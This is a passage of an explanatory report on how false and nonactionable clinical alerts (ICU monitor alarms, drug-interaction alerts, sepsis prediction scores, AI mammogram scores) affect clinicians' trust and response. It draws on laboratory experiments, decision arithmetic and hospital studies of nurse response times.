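# Clinicians' trust in automated alerts after false alarms, and whether it recovers

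## What is a false alert, and when is trust in alerts calibrated?

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians warnings, risk scores, diagnoses or advice about a particular patient. Hospitals use it at the bedside, for prescribing and for reading radiology images. Much of its output is wrong or unimportant, and clinicians learn to ignore some of it. Researchers in medicine and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have asked how false warnings affect clinicians' trust, and whether that trust returns once the warnings improve. The answers depend a good deal on how one defines false warnings and trust.

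In this report, "alert" mostly refers to four everyday kinds of output. A bedside monitor in an intensive care unit (ICU) tracks heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a value crosses a limit. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues counted more than 13 million alarm starts in under two years in the ICUs of one large German university hospital (*Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, 2025). Prescribing software shows a drug-interaction alert when a doctor orders a drug that may react badly with one the patient already takes. A sepsis model reads the electronic record and estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. The widely used model from the records company Epic Systems computes a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and staff receive an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital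 has chosen. An image-reading program gives a mammogram a risk score for cancer and marks suspicious spots. The word "alarm" is best kept for alerts from bedside monitors and similar devices.

### False alerts and unimportant ones

A false alarm is an alert for a condition that is not present. ICU staff often cause false alarms by disturbing the sensors when they suction a breathing tube, clean a patient's mouth or turn the patient. A nonactionable alert calls for no clinical action. It may be false, or true but unimportant, as when a heart rate briefly passes its limit by two beats per minute.

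Papers define "nonactionable" differently. *Staff perspectives on the influence of patient characteristics on alarm management* uses the term only for alarms whose measurement was correct, which excludes false alarms. *Patient Monitoring Alarms in an Intensive Care Unit* includes false positives, which is the wider sense given above. The choice of definition can change the reported share of nonactionable alarms even when the alarms are the same. *Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data* describes a study in which observers logged 2,942 alarms over 298 monitored hours and judged 86% false, 6% true but clinically irrelevant, and 8% true and significant. The nonactionable share is 92% in the wider sense and 6% in the narrower one.

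*Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* describes a study that classified alarms differently again. During a week of observation in a paediatric ICU, staff recorded 2,176 alarms and classed them as false (68%), significant (5%) or "induced" by staff handling the patient (26%). Counting the induced alarms as false would raise the false share to about 94%. The difference between the 68% here and the 86% from the other unit may therefore reflect only how the alarms were classified, not better monitors in this unit.

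What counts as action is also a matter of convention. Under the international standard for medical alarms, an alarm is actionable if staff should intervene within a certain time to prevent or counteract physiological deterioration. To let a computer apply this definition to old records, Klopfenstein and colleagues counted an alarm as actionable if staff did intervene in the time window, for example by raising the oxygen or changing a drug dose. Checking on the patient or adjusting the alarm limit does not count, so an alarm is nonactionable if a nurse comes to the bedside and sees that the patient is fine. Ruppel objected to such a strict reading of relevance in *AJCC Article*, a notice from the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses. ICU nurses may use alarms to follow changes in a patient's condition, and an alarm can inform them even when they don't need to act at that moment.

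Whether a sepsis alert is false can depend on how sepsis is defined, and medicine has several working definitions. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran Epic's model silently on 198,494 hospital encounters and checked the same scores against three definitions. At thresholds that balanced missed cases against false alerts, 11.4% of flagged encounters met the definition most common in research, 6.8% met the one US regulators use for quality reporting, and 5.9% met the one designed for public health surveillance.

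These distinctions matter for trust because a false alarm is evidence that the device measures or predicts badly, while a true but trivial alarm is evidence that someone has set the limit too tight. Changing the limit fixes the second problem without a better sensor. If researchers report only the total number of "nuisance" alarms, readers can't tell which kind the clinicians were reacting to.

### How often an alert is true

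An alerting system's sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition for whom it gives an alert, and its specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom it gives none. Its positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that are given for patients who have the condition. Clinicians encounter positive predictive value in practice, because when they see an alert they do not yet know whether the patient has the condition.

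Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 patients, of whom 10 have the condition, with a tool whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. It flags 9 of the 10. It also flags 10% of the 990 healthy patients, which makes 99 false alerts. Of 108 alerts, 9 are true, or about 8%. A tool that is "90% accurate" in both respects is thus wrong eleven times for every time it is right. The general formula is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

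where prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition.

| Patients with the condition, of 1,000 | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 9.9 | 99 | 9% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| 100 | 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

Raising the specificity to 99% increases the share of alerts that are true from 8% to about 48%, while raising the sensitivity to 99% barely changes it, because there are only ten patients to find. Using the original tool on a ward where the condition is ten times as common increases the share by about as much as the higher specificity does.

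Real tools show the same pattern. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied the second version of Epic's model at four US health systems, with the threshold at each set so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Specificity was 96% at a hospital in Cleveland and 88% at one in Oregon. Yet alerts were true less often in Cleveland (20%) than in Oregon (26%), because sepsis occurred in 1.8% of the Cleveland encounters and 6.4% of the Oregon ones. Across the four systems, the positive predictive value ranged from 13% to 26%. It is lower in breast screening, where cancer is rarer still. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, treated the 5% of Norwegian screening mammograms with the highest scores as positive, and slightly over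 10% of those showed cancer.

A hospital can cut false alerts by raising the alert threshold, but it then misses more cases. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of seven studies of screening mammograms, pooled results at different thresholds of one commercial program. From the lowest threshold to the highest, the proportion of false positives fell from about 72% to about 11%, while the proportion of missed cancers rose from 0.02% to 0.12%. The increase from 8% to 48% in the worked example came with no loss of sensitivity, so it would take a better tool rather than a stricter setting of the old one.

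The positive predictive value also depends on whether one counts hospitalizations or individual predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated Epic's second model on 31,951 hospitalizations both ways. When they used only the highest score from each hospitalization, 14.5% of positives were true, or about six false positives for each true one. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours, about 4% were true, or 24 false positives for each true one. Clinicians receive alerts one at a time, so the lower figure is probably closer to their experience, although it would change with a longer or shorter window.

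### Trust, reliance and what a system deserves

Trust is a person's belief that a system will perform well, and researchers usually measure it by asking for a rating. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system's output decide what one does. The distinction owes much to Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which treated trust as an attitude that rests on beliefs about a system and guides reliance without fully determining it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and a nurse who thinks little of a monitor may still answer every alarm because the ward's rules require it. The difference limits what we can conclude from the clinical literature. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*, a 2025 review by Tun, Rahman and colleagues, found 27 studies, 16 of which used qualitative methods such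 as interviews and focus groups. We can learn from such studies what clinicians think of a tool, but much less about what they do when it flags a patient.

Reliance has two parts. Compliance is acting when the system alerts, as when a nurse goes to the bed because the alarm sounds. Reliance on silence is not checking when the system gives no alert, as when a nurse leaves a patient alone because no alarm has sounded. The split comes from Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, which calls the two parts "compliance" and "reliance". Many later authors follow that usage, so "reliance" in a paper on warnings often means only reliance on silence, while in a paper on AI advice it usually means following the advice.

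Compliance should depend on how often alerts are true, and reliance on silence should depend on how often silence is correct. In the worked example with 90% specificity, the tool stays silent for 892 patients and misses one of them, so its silence is correct 99.9% of the time, while its alerts are correct 8% of the time. A clinician could sensibly doubt nearly every alert from this tool and still be reassured when it gives none, though only modestly, because 99% of the patients were healthy to begin with.

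Compliance with alerts is hard to observe. It is usually measured by overrides, in which a clinician dismisses an alert without doing what it advises. At the hospital studied in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, prescribers overrode 98.9% of about 101,000 drug-allergy alerts in 2023. The most common reason they gave, in 43% of cases, was that they had noted the problem and would take precautions. The software logged an override every time, although some prescribers may have read the alert, kept the drug and watched the patient more closely, while others may have clicked whatever closed the window fastest.

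Trust is calibrated when it matches how often the system is right in the situation at hand. Lee and See called trust that exceeds a system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They added that good trust is also specific, meaning that it differs between functions of the same machine and changes as their performance changes. A nurse with specific trust might believe the heart-rate alarm but doubt the oxygen alarm on the same monitor, and would reconsider that doubt after an engineer replaced the oxygen sensor. One danger of overtrust is overreliance, which means following a system when it is wrong. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, discusses this under the name automation bias.

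Ignoring an alert can therefore be right. Let p be the probability that an alert is true, B the benefit of acting on a true alert, and H the harm of acting on a false one. Acting does more good than harm on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. If 8% of alerts are true, the benefit must be more than 11.5 times the harm. A quick look at a patient who may be in cardiac arrest is easily justified at that rate, but a course of strong antibiotics may not be. If 48% of alerts are true, the benefit need only slightly exceed the harm. A clinician who reasons well could therefore act on nearly all alerts of one kind and few of another.

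Clinicians also know things that the alert leaves out. Martiniussen and colleagues had two radiologists review 120 cancer-free mammograms that two AI models had both scored in the top 5%. The radiologists rated 93% of the mammograms with earlier images for comparison as plainly negative, and 58% of those without. They knew beforehand that none of the women had cancer, which must have made the AI marks easier to dismiss, but they knew this for both halves of the set.

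Drug alerts offer a more direct test because experts can review whether each override was appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who most often overrode drug-interaction alerts in a group of US primary care practices. Researchers judged 68% of the 496 overrides appropriate. The others exposed patients to real risks, such as sharp falls in blood pressure. The figure may not hold for the average doctor, who overrides fewer alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed 23 studies, in which the appropriate share ranged from 29% to 100%. A hospital's override rate is therefore not enough to show whether its doctors are careless or its alerts are poor.

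The same caution applies when clinicians respond less to alerts over time. Many authors attribute this decline to alarm fatigue, a weakening of response after exposure to many nonactionable alarms, but this explanation is disputed. The decline may equally be a correction, if clinicians trusted a new tool too much at first.

"Recovery" can therefore mean that trust or reliance returns to its earlier level, or that it reaches the level the system's current accuracy justifies. Suppose doctors act on 80% of a new tool's alerts, discover that only 8% are true, and drop to 20%. If the tool stays the same, a return to 80% would be recovery in the first sense, but the doctors would be relying on the tool too much. If engineers raise its specificity to 99%, so that 48% of alerts are true, doctors who still act on only 20% are probably ignoring alerts that now merit action, but 80% isn't necessarily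 the right figure either. The two meanings coincide only when the earlier level was well calibrated, for instance when a dependable tool makes a single conspicuous error.

Wong and colleagues studied four health systems that had all used the first version of Epic's sepsis model before installing the second. At equal sensitivity, 7% to 14% of the first version's alerts were true, compared with 13% to 26% of the second's. Clinicians there had reason to take the new alerts more seriously, even though at least 74% of them were still false.

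## Why do people respond less after false alarms?

Safety alarms give many false warnings partly by design. Engineers who want to miss as few emergencies as possible set the threshold so low that the system reports even slight deviations from normal. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this as the fail-safe approach. People who work with such systems often come to answer alarms late or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. They may respond less because they no longer believe the alarm, as the name suggests, but also because they have become desensitised to it, have too much other work, or sensibly judge that it doesn't need a response.

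### Four explanations

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz used threats of electric shock to study learned disbelief in the experiments in *Cry Wolf* (1984). Three successive warnings, A, B and C, led up to the shock, and participants had three minutes from the start of Warning A to protect themselves. Breznitz studied their fear and protective behaviour, and found a fairly strong and reliable "false alarm effect", the loss of credibility after a threat that comes to nothing. Most of the people who protected themselves did so as soon as Warning A began, so he designed another experiment that limited the time for deciding. Other experiments varied the pacing of the warnings and the probability of the shock, and one tested whether explaining the causes of a false alarm would restore credibility.

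If clinicians respond less because they no longer believe the alerts, their response rate should fall after false alarms but not after true ones. It may also stay low after the device improves, because clinicians who have stopped responding have little chance to notice the improvement.

Desensitization is a simpler process in which people and animals react less to almost any repeated stimulus, whatever it means. If this is why people respond less, true alarms should weaken their responses as much as false ones do, and a quiet period or a new sound should restore them.

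A person may also believe an alarm but leave it unanswered because other work is more pressing. If so, responses should fall as workload rises and recover as soon as it drops, without any need to rebuild trust. Or people may be judging correctly that an alert is weak evidence. They should then respond less only where the burden of answering outweighs the benefit, and respond more once they learn that the alerts have become more accurate or that more is at stake.

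These explanations are hard to separate in a hospital, because a unit with more false alarms usually also has more noise and more work. A nurse who is slow to reach the bedside there may distrust the alarm, be desensitized to the sound, be busy, or have correctly judged that the alarm is false. An experimenter can separate distrust from desensitization by repeating the same sound and varying only whether the danger is real. *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness* reports such an experiment on Western Australian magpies, which heard eight recorded alarm calls in a row, with or without a snake present. Without the snake, the share of time the birds spent on watch fell from 59% after the first call to 9% after the eighth. With the snake, it went from 72% to 56%, which the researchers treated as no real change. Repetition alone can't explain such a large difference,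 though birds that could see the snake may have been watching it rather than responding to the calls.

### How response changes with the share of true alerts

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, varied the share of warnings that were true (the positive predictive value) in the laboratory and measured how quickly people responded. According to the summary by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, people mostly responded immediately when 39% or more of the warnings were true. At 25%, the lowest value tested, they clearly shifted to slow responses. Because those two values are fairly close, the result looks more like a threshold effect than a gradual loss of trust with each false alarm.

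In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding coordination task while presenting alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. The alarms used sounds from civilian cockpits and had three colour-coded levels of urgency. About 90% of the students answered roughly the same proportion of alarms as were true, a pattern known as probability matching. The other 10% or so answered either all of the alarms or none.

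*The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), the dissertation behind the paper, reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also had significant but modest effects. So overload was probably not the main reason these students skipped alarms, although a student with two computer tasks has much less to do than a nurse with several sick patients.

Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy for making correct choices when a person can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who answers all of them is correct 75% of the time. A person who answers a random 75% is correct only 62.5% of the time, counting both true alarms answered (0.75 × 0.75) and false alarms skipped (0.25 × 0.25).

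*Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016) reports that people also matched in choices with money at stake, even when they could not have found or exploited any pattern in the outcomes. Many of the matchers rated the better strategy as superior once the experimenters described it. On the cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people stop to question an intuitive answer, matchers scored lower than people who used the better strategy. Matching therefore seems to be a habit that people can override by thinking deliberately, but often don't. If clinicians match, a hospital might change their behaviour by explaining the arithmetic, even if their opinion of the alarm stays the same.

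### When an alert is worth answering

The arithmetic is short. Let C be the cost of checking on a patient, M the cost of leaving a true alert unanswered, and p the probability that the alert is true. Assume that a check always prevents the loss. Answering costs C whether the alert is true or false. Ignoring it costs M with probability p, or p × M on average. An alert is therefore worth answering when

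p > C ÷ M.

This is the earlier rule, p × B > (1 − p) × H, where the benefit of acting on a true alert (B) is M − C and the harm of acting on a false one (H) is C.

Of the 108 alerts from the screening tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, 9 were true, or 8.3%. If a check counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 100, answering an alert is worthwhile when its chance of being true is above 1%, so every alert from this tool is worth answering. The average loss is 1 per alert if a clinician answers them all and 8.3 if they ignore them all. A clinician who matches their response rate to the share of true alerts would answer 8.3% of them at random, which adds about 0.08 per alert in checks. Leaving the other 91.7% unanswered, at an average loss of 8.3 each, adds about 7.6. The total is about 7.7 per alert, which is nearly as bad as ignoring the tool completely.

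| Share of alerts that are true | Cost of a miss, if a check costs 1 | Cost per alert: answer all | Cost per alert: match | Cost per alert: ignore all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | 100 | 1 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| 48% | 100 | 1 | 25.4 | 48 |
| 8.3% | 10 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

If a clinician answers a random fraction r of alerts, the expected loss per alert is r × C + (1 − r) × p × M. This is linear in r, so the loss is lowest when the clinician answers either every alert or none. Answering a random fraction in between does equally well only when p is exactly at the threshold. When the loss from a miss is only 10, as in the last row of the table, ignoring every alert gives the lowest expected loss by a small margin.

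Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, makes a similar argument in evolutionary medicine to explain why the body produces so much apparently needless pain, cough and anxiety. These responses do little harm compared with failing to respond to a real danger, so a well-regulated system should give many false alarms. Someone who reasons this way would tolerate a smoke detector that reacts to toast, and would still check when it went off.

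The assumptions that clinicians pick alerts at random and that every check is equally burdensome often fail on a ward. A nurse who can see the patient, or who knows that a sensor is loose, can answer the alerts that are more likely to be real and skip the rest, which may well be better than answering all of them. And when one nurse has three patients in trouble, going to a fourth means leaving someone who needs help. If that raises the burden of a check from 1 to 10, the threshold for responding rises from 1% to 10%, which is above the chance that one of the tool's alerts is real. Overload is then hard to distinguish from reasonable discounting of alerts, because the workload makes the discounting reasonable.

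Manzey and colleagues came close to testing the rule in an experiment where 56 students played the operator of a chemical plant. A control system flagged containers of the product as faulty with a red light or passed them with a green one. The students decided whether to send each container for rework while also doing mental arithmetic, and they had no other data on the containers. The share of alarms that were true was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the group. After 100 practice decisions with feedback, the experimenters showed the students exactly how often the system was right and wrong. A correct decision earned two points and an incorrect one lost two, which puts the threshold at 50%.

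The average response rates looked like matching, at least in the groups where half of the alarms or fewer were true, but they combined students who behaved very differently, and few individuals followed the average pattern. By the second block of trials, 35 of the 56 students had settled on answering, or ignoring, at least 90% of alarms. In the groups with 70% or 90% true alarms, 16 of 21 students answered nearly all of them. In the other three groups, 16 of 35 students ignored more than 90%, another 16 answered some and skipped others, and 3 answered every alarm.

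Bliss and colleagues had found far more matching. The practice and the exact figures may have helped Manzey's students reason about the odds, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

The students who mixed their responses tended to respond too often. They responded to 20%, 47%, 66% and 84% of alarms when 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% were true, although the 47% rate did not differ significantly from 30%. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students hesitated to simply ignore an alarm and compromised by trying to match their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. An earlier experiment by Meyer, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, found a similar pattern. Participants adjusted only partly to how valid a warning was and kept responding to worthless ones throughout, especially when the display merged the warning with the information they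 were judging.

In the group with 10% true alarms, students answered only about 16% of alarms in the second block, but they would have earned the most points by ignoring every alarm. The scoring counted a missed fault and a needless rework as equally bad. In most of medicine, a missed emergency is much worse than a wasted check, so ignoring alarms, which earned points in the laboratory, could be a serious mistake on a ward.

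The experiment also gives some evidence on desensitization in people. Because the system's error rates were fixed, students in the group with 90% true alarms saw a red light for about 73 of every 100 containers, compared with about 42 in the group with 10% true alarms. The students who saw more alarms responded to nearly all of them, so accuracy mattered more than the number of alarms, at least over two 13-minute blocks. A 12-hour shift beside loud monitors may affect the senses in ways that a short session cannot.

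In three further experiments, which brought the total to 256 participants, Manzey and colleagues let people check an alarm against the raw data before deciding. With this option, people ignored far fewer alarms, even when checking took more effort. Adding another task to their workload, however, changed the result. The large benefit of being able to check suggests that people had not simply stopped caring about the alarms.

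### Do false alarms also damage reliance on silence?

Meyer argued that compliance with alerts and reliance on silence depend on different facts. If so, an ideal operator would answer fewer alerts after false alarms without watching more closely between alerts. After misses, the operator would watch more closely but would still trust the alerts as much as before.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006, published as a journal article in 2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether people behave like this. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge for unsafe readings, which took some arithmetic to recognize. The gauge showed an unsafe reading in 40 of the 80 scored trials. One group worked without help, and another had a voice alert that was always right. For a third group, the alert caught all 40 unsafe readings but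 also gave 32 false alarms, so 56% of its alerts were true. For the last group, it gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 unsafe readings.

False alarms reduced compliance, as expected. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect aid. The false-alarm group agreed with 93% of the true alerts and 35% of the false ones, and Dixon and colleagues think they were checking the gauge before they answered. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alerts in 0.37 seconds, so misses did not visibly reduce compliance.

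The disputed finding is that students with the false-alarm-prone aid did worse at the joystick task than students with the perfect aid even before any alert had come, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. An ideal operator could have ignored the gauge until the voice sounded, because this aid never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms harm both kinds of behaviour and do more damage overall than misses.

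The groups had only eight students each, and the false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials. Students may have glanced at the gauge in advance because an alert was almost certain. Dixon and colleagues doubted this, because the same students then took longer to decide. The researchers also suggested that the frequent voice alerts were themselves distracting, and that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. A false alarm is obvious to anyone who looks at the gauge, but a miss may go unnoticed until the end of the trial. People who notice mainly the false alarms may come to think the aid is generally bad and stop distinguishing between its alerts and its silence.

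Manzey's students showed no such spillover. Even when only 10%, 30% or 50% of the red lights were correct, every student accepted at least 90% of the green ones. But those students had no gauge to check, so the experimenters could not have detected extra watchfulness. They could see only whether a student overruled a green light, which is a much bigger step than glancing at a gauge.

If false alarms do more damage than misses because they are easier to notice, the difference should disappear when both errors are equally easy to see. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites a 2006 experiment by Madhavan and colleagues in which easy misses and easy false alarms had similar effects on trust. Jackson, Sato and colleagues matched the two errors more directly in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (2026). Their 68 participants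 monitored drones with a collision-avoidance aid. According to *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025), the aid was right either all of the time or 70% of the time, and in some conditions its errors were mostly false alarms or mostly misses.

Both kinds of error lowered trust by similar amounts, and trust grew during the experiment only with the perfect aid. But participants complied less with the false-alarm-prone aid than with the miss-prone one, and relied less on the miss-prone aid's silence. This supports only a weak form of Meyer's division. Jackson and colleagues compared two faulty aids with each other, so false alarms may also have affected reliance on silence, though less than misses did.

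Yamani adds that differences in trust statistically accounted for the effect of errors on compliance, but not for their effect on reliance on the system's silence. A trust questionnaire may therefore help predict whether people will answer an alert, but be of little use in predicting whether they will check when the system is quiet.

In hospitals, false alarms are usually easier to notice than misses. A nurse who goes to the bedside can often see within seconds that an alarm was false, but a patient whose sepsis the software missed may deteriorate hours later, under another team's care. If Dixon and colleagues are right that noticeability matters, clinicians will tend to judge a system by its false alarms even when its misses do more harm.

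Which error is worse for performance also depends on the task. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* reports that an alerting system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task, and concludes that higher false alarm rates can be justified. Errors can also combine. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* describes a 2024 fault-detection experiment in which an AI sometimes missed the real fault and highlighted a fault-free area in the same image. This double error did more harm than a miss and a false alarm added together.

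### Air traffic controllers and skilled operators

The best-known counterexample to the cry-wolf effect is a study of air traffic controllers at work. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft are about to come too close together. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined the radar tracks around 497 such alerts at five facilities. For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether and how soon an aircraft then changed its path, and whether the aircraft lost their required separation. They found that 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more losses of separation. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

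This is good evidence that false alerts need not lead to neglect, but it conflicts less with the laboratory work than it seems to. On average 53% of the alerts were true, and Getty's participants still responded quickly when only 39% were. Controllers also watch the aircraft on radar all the time, so they can check an alert with little effort, and missing a true one could lead to a collision. Under the threshold rule, they should therefore respond even when far fewer alerts are true. A comparison of five facilities also has little power to detect a moderate effect.

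Other reported rates of false alerts in air traffic control are much higher. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft en route and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances. They based the estimate partly on how often controllers responded, so it cannot show whether controllers neglected alerts that mattered. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) describes a system in West Africa where experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months as false. When only 0.6% of alerts are true, checking each one is worthwhile only if missing a true alert is at least about 158 times as bad as making a check. A collision is easily that bad, but controllers would probably still stop treating every such alert as urgent.

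Driving simulator studies have produced mixed results. In the second experiment of *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warning sounds whether or not they were highly reliable. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often at different false alarm rates, and others in which false alarms reduced compliance. Drivers who can see the road for themselves may not need the warnings much.

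The controllers' habit of acting early complicates the comparison between facilities in another way, because an operator's skill changes the predictive value of the warnings. A good operator prevents many of the events that should trigger an alert. Because these events become rarer while the detector stays the same, a smaller share of its alerts is true. Meyer and Bitan demonstrated this in *Why better operators receive worse warnings* (2002), first mathematically for simple yes-or-no warnings and then in an experiment in which people controlled a simulated industrial process.

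On a ward where 10 of 1,000 patients develop the condition, 8.3% of the screening tool's alerts are true. If nurses on another ward spot the early signs and prevent half of these cases without the tool, it gives 4.5 true alerts and 99.5 false ones per 1,000 patients, so 4.3% are true. If they prevent nine cases out of ten, the share falls to 0.9%. This is below the 1% threshold for checking an alert when a miss is counted as 100 times as bad as a check. These nurses would then be right to ignore the alerts, though nurses on the first ward should respond to every one.

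Something similar may have happened in the air traffic study. If the best controllers separate aircraft before an alert can sound, their facilities will have fewer true alerts and therefore a higher share of false ones. Those controllers probably also respond fastest to the true alerts that remain. Skill would then both raise the false alert rate and shorten response times, which could hide a real cry-wolf effect in a comparison of facilities. Comparisons of hospital wards by false alarm rate have the same problem unless they also measure how well staff prevent emergencies.

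## Do nurses respond more slowly to bedside monitors after false alarms?

Intensive care monitors give a far higher share of false alarms than most laboratory systems do. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult ICUs at a San Francisco hospital over 31 days, a total of more than 2.5 million alarms from 461 patients. Most were silent on-screen messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists then compared 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm with the recorded signals and judged 88.8% of the alarms false.

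The share of alarms that were false varied by type. It was 32% for ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers and stops pumping), 67% for asystole (no heartbeat), 87% for ventricular tachycardia (a dangerously fast rhythm) and 97% for ventricular bradycardia (a very slow one). A nurse who trusted all of the monitor's alarms equally would therefore misjudge most of them.

One patient accounted for 5,725 of the checked alarms, or 45%. This person's heartbeat gave weak signals in most of the electrical leads, so the software kept missing beats. Even if all of this patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

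Many of the true alarms needed no treatment. Of 502 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode automatically. Only 12 of the other 168 lasted 30 seconds, the duration at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. The monitors gave 3,861 ventricular tachycardia alarms in total, more than 300 for each of those 12.

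By 2015, few researchers had tested whether frequent alarms slow nurses down. Paine, Goel and colleagues searched the literature up to April 2015 for *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* and found 24 observational studies, in which the share of alarms that called for action ranged from less than 1% to 36%. Nine of the studies looked at how nurses responded, but only two compared nurses' response times for patients with many alarms and patients with few.

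### Slower responses to patients with many alarms

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. Half of the 40 sessions were in intensive care, with children who needed a ventilator or drugs to support the heart, and half were on a general ward. Up to six cameras per room recorded the child, the monitor, and the doors and windows.

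The cameras captured 5,070 alarms. Research assistants classified them, and a physician checked nearly all the classifications. An alarm counted as actionable if it was correct and led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. Among alarms about the child's condition rather than the equipment, 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on the ward.

The researchers then timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in through a door or window after each potentially critical alarm that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They compared these times with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same child in the previous two hours.

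| Unit | Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Alarms timed | Minutes until half had a response | Minutes until 90% had a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 18.6 |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 22.5 |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| Ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 44.6 |
| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 63.8 |

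In intensive care, the median response time rose tenfold from the group with the fewest preceding alarms to the group with the most, although only 27 alarms fell in that last group. On the ward, the median hardly changed and was shortest after 80 or more alarms. Only the slowest responses there got slower. The slowest tenth took over an hour in the group with the most preceding alarms, compared with 25 minutes or more in the group with the fewest. A nurse who arrives an hour after an alarm has probably come for some other reason, so these long times probably reflect alarms that the nurse ignored.

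Bonafide and colleagues wrote that alarm fatigue could explain the pattern, but they had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or for how ill each child was. A child whose monitor alarms 80 times in two hours may be very sick or very restless. Either way, the nurse has probably already spent a lot of time in that room and fallen behind on other work.

The study also can't separate fatigue from learning, because the researchers counted only alarms from the same child. A nurse who has found that child's sensor loose five times might reasonably wait when the sixth alarm sounds, yet still hurry to the child next door. Lee and See would call this specific trust, and it may be well calibrated.

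The earlier alarms were also not mainly false, at least in intensive care. About 76% of intensive care alarms about the child's condition were correct, so most of the nonactionable ones (roughly 72%) were true but unimportant. On the ward, where the monitors had more trouble reading oxygen levels, only about 38% of the nonactionable ones were true. These percentages exclude equipment and ventilator alarms, which the researchers also counted as exposure. Still, nurses slowed most clearly in intensive care, where the monitors were more often right, which is hard to explain if nurses slow down because they stop believing the monitor.

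The other study in the review, by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues, timed nurses' responses to low-oxygen alarms on an adult ward and looked at false alarms separately. According to Paine and colleagues, nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to patients in the highest quarter for number of alarms, compared with 45.4 seconds for those in the lowest. But exposure to false alarms was not associated with response time. The review also lists an older study from a cardiac unit, in which nurses responded more slowly when a smaller share of their alarms was valid. Those nurses also had sicker patients, so the result may reflect workload.

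### A larger study that found no link

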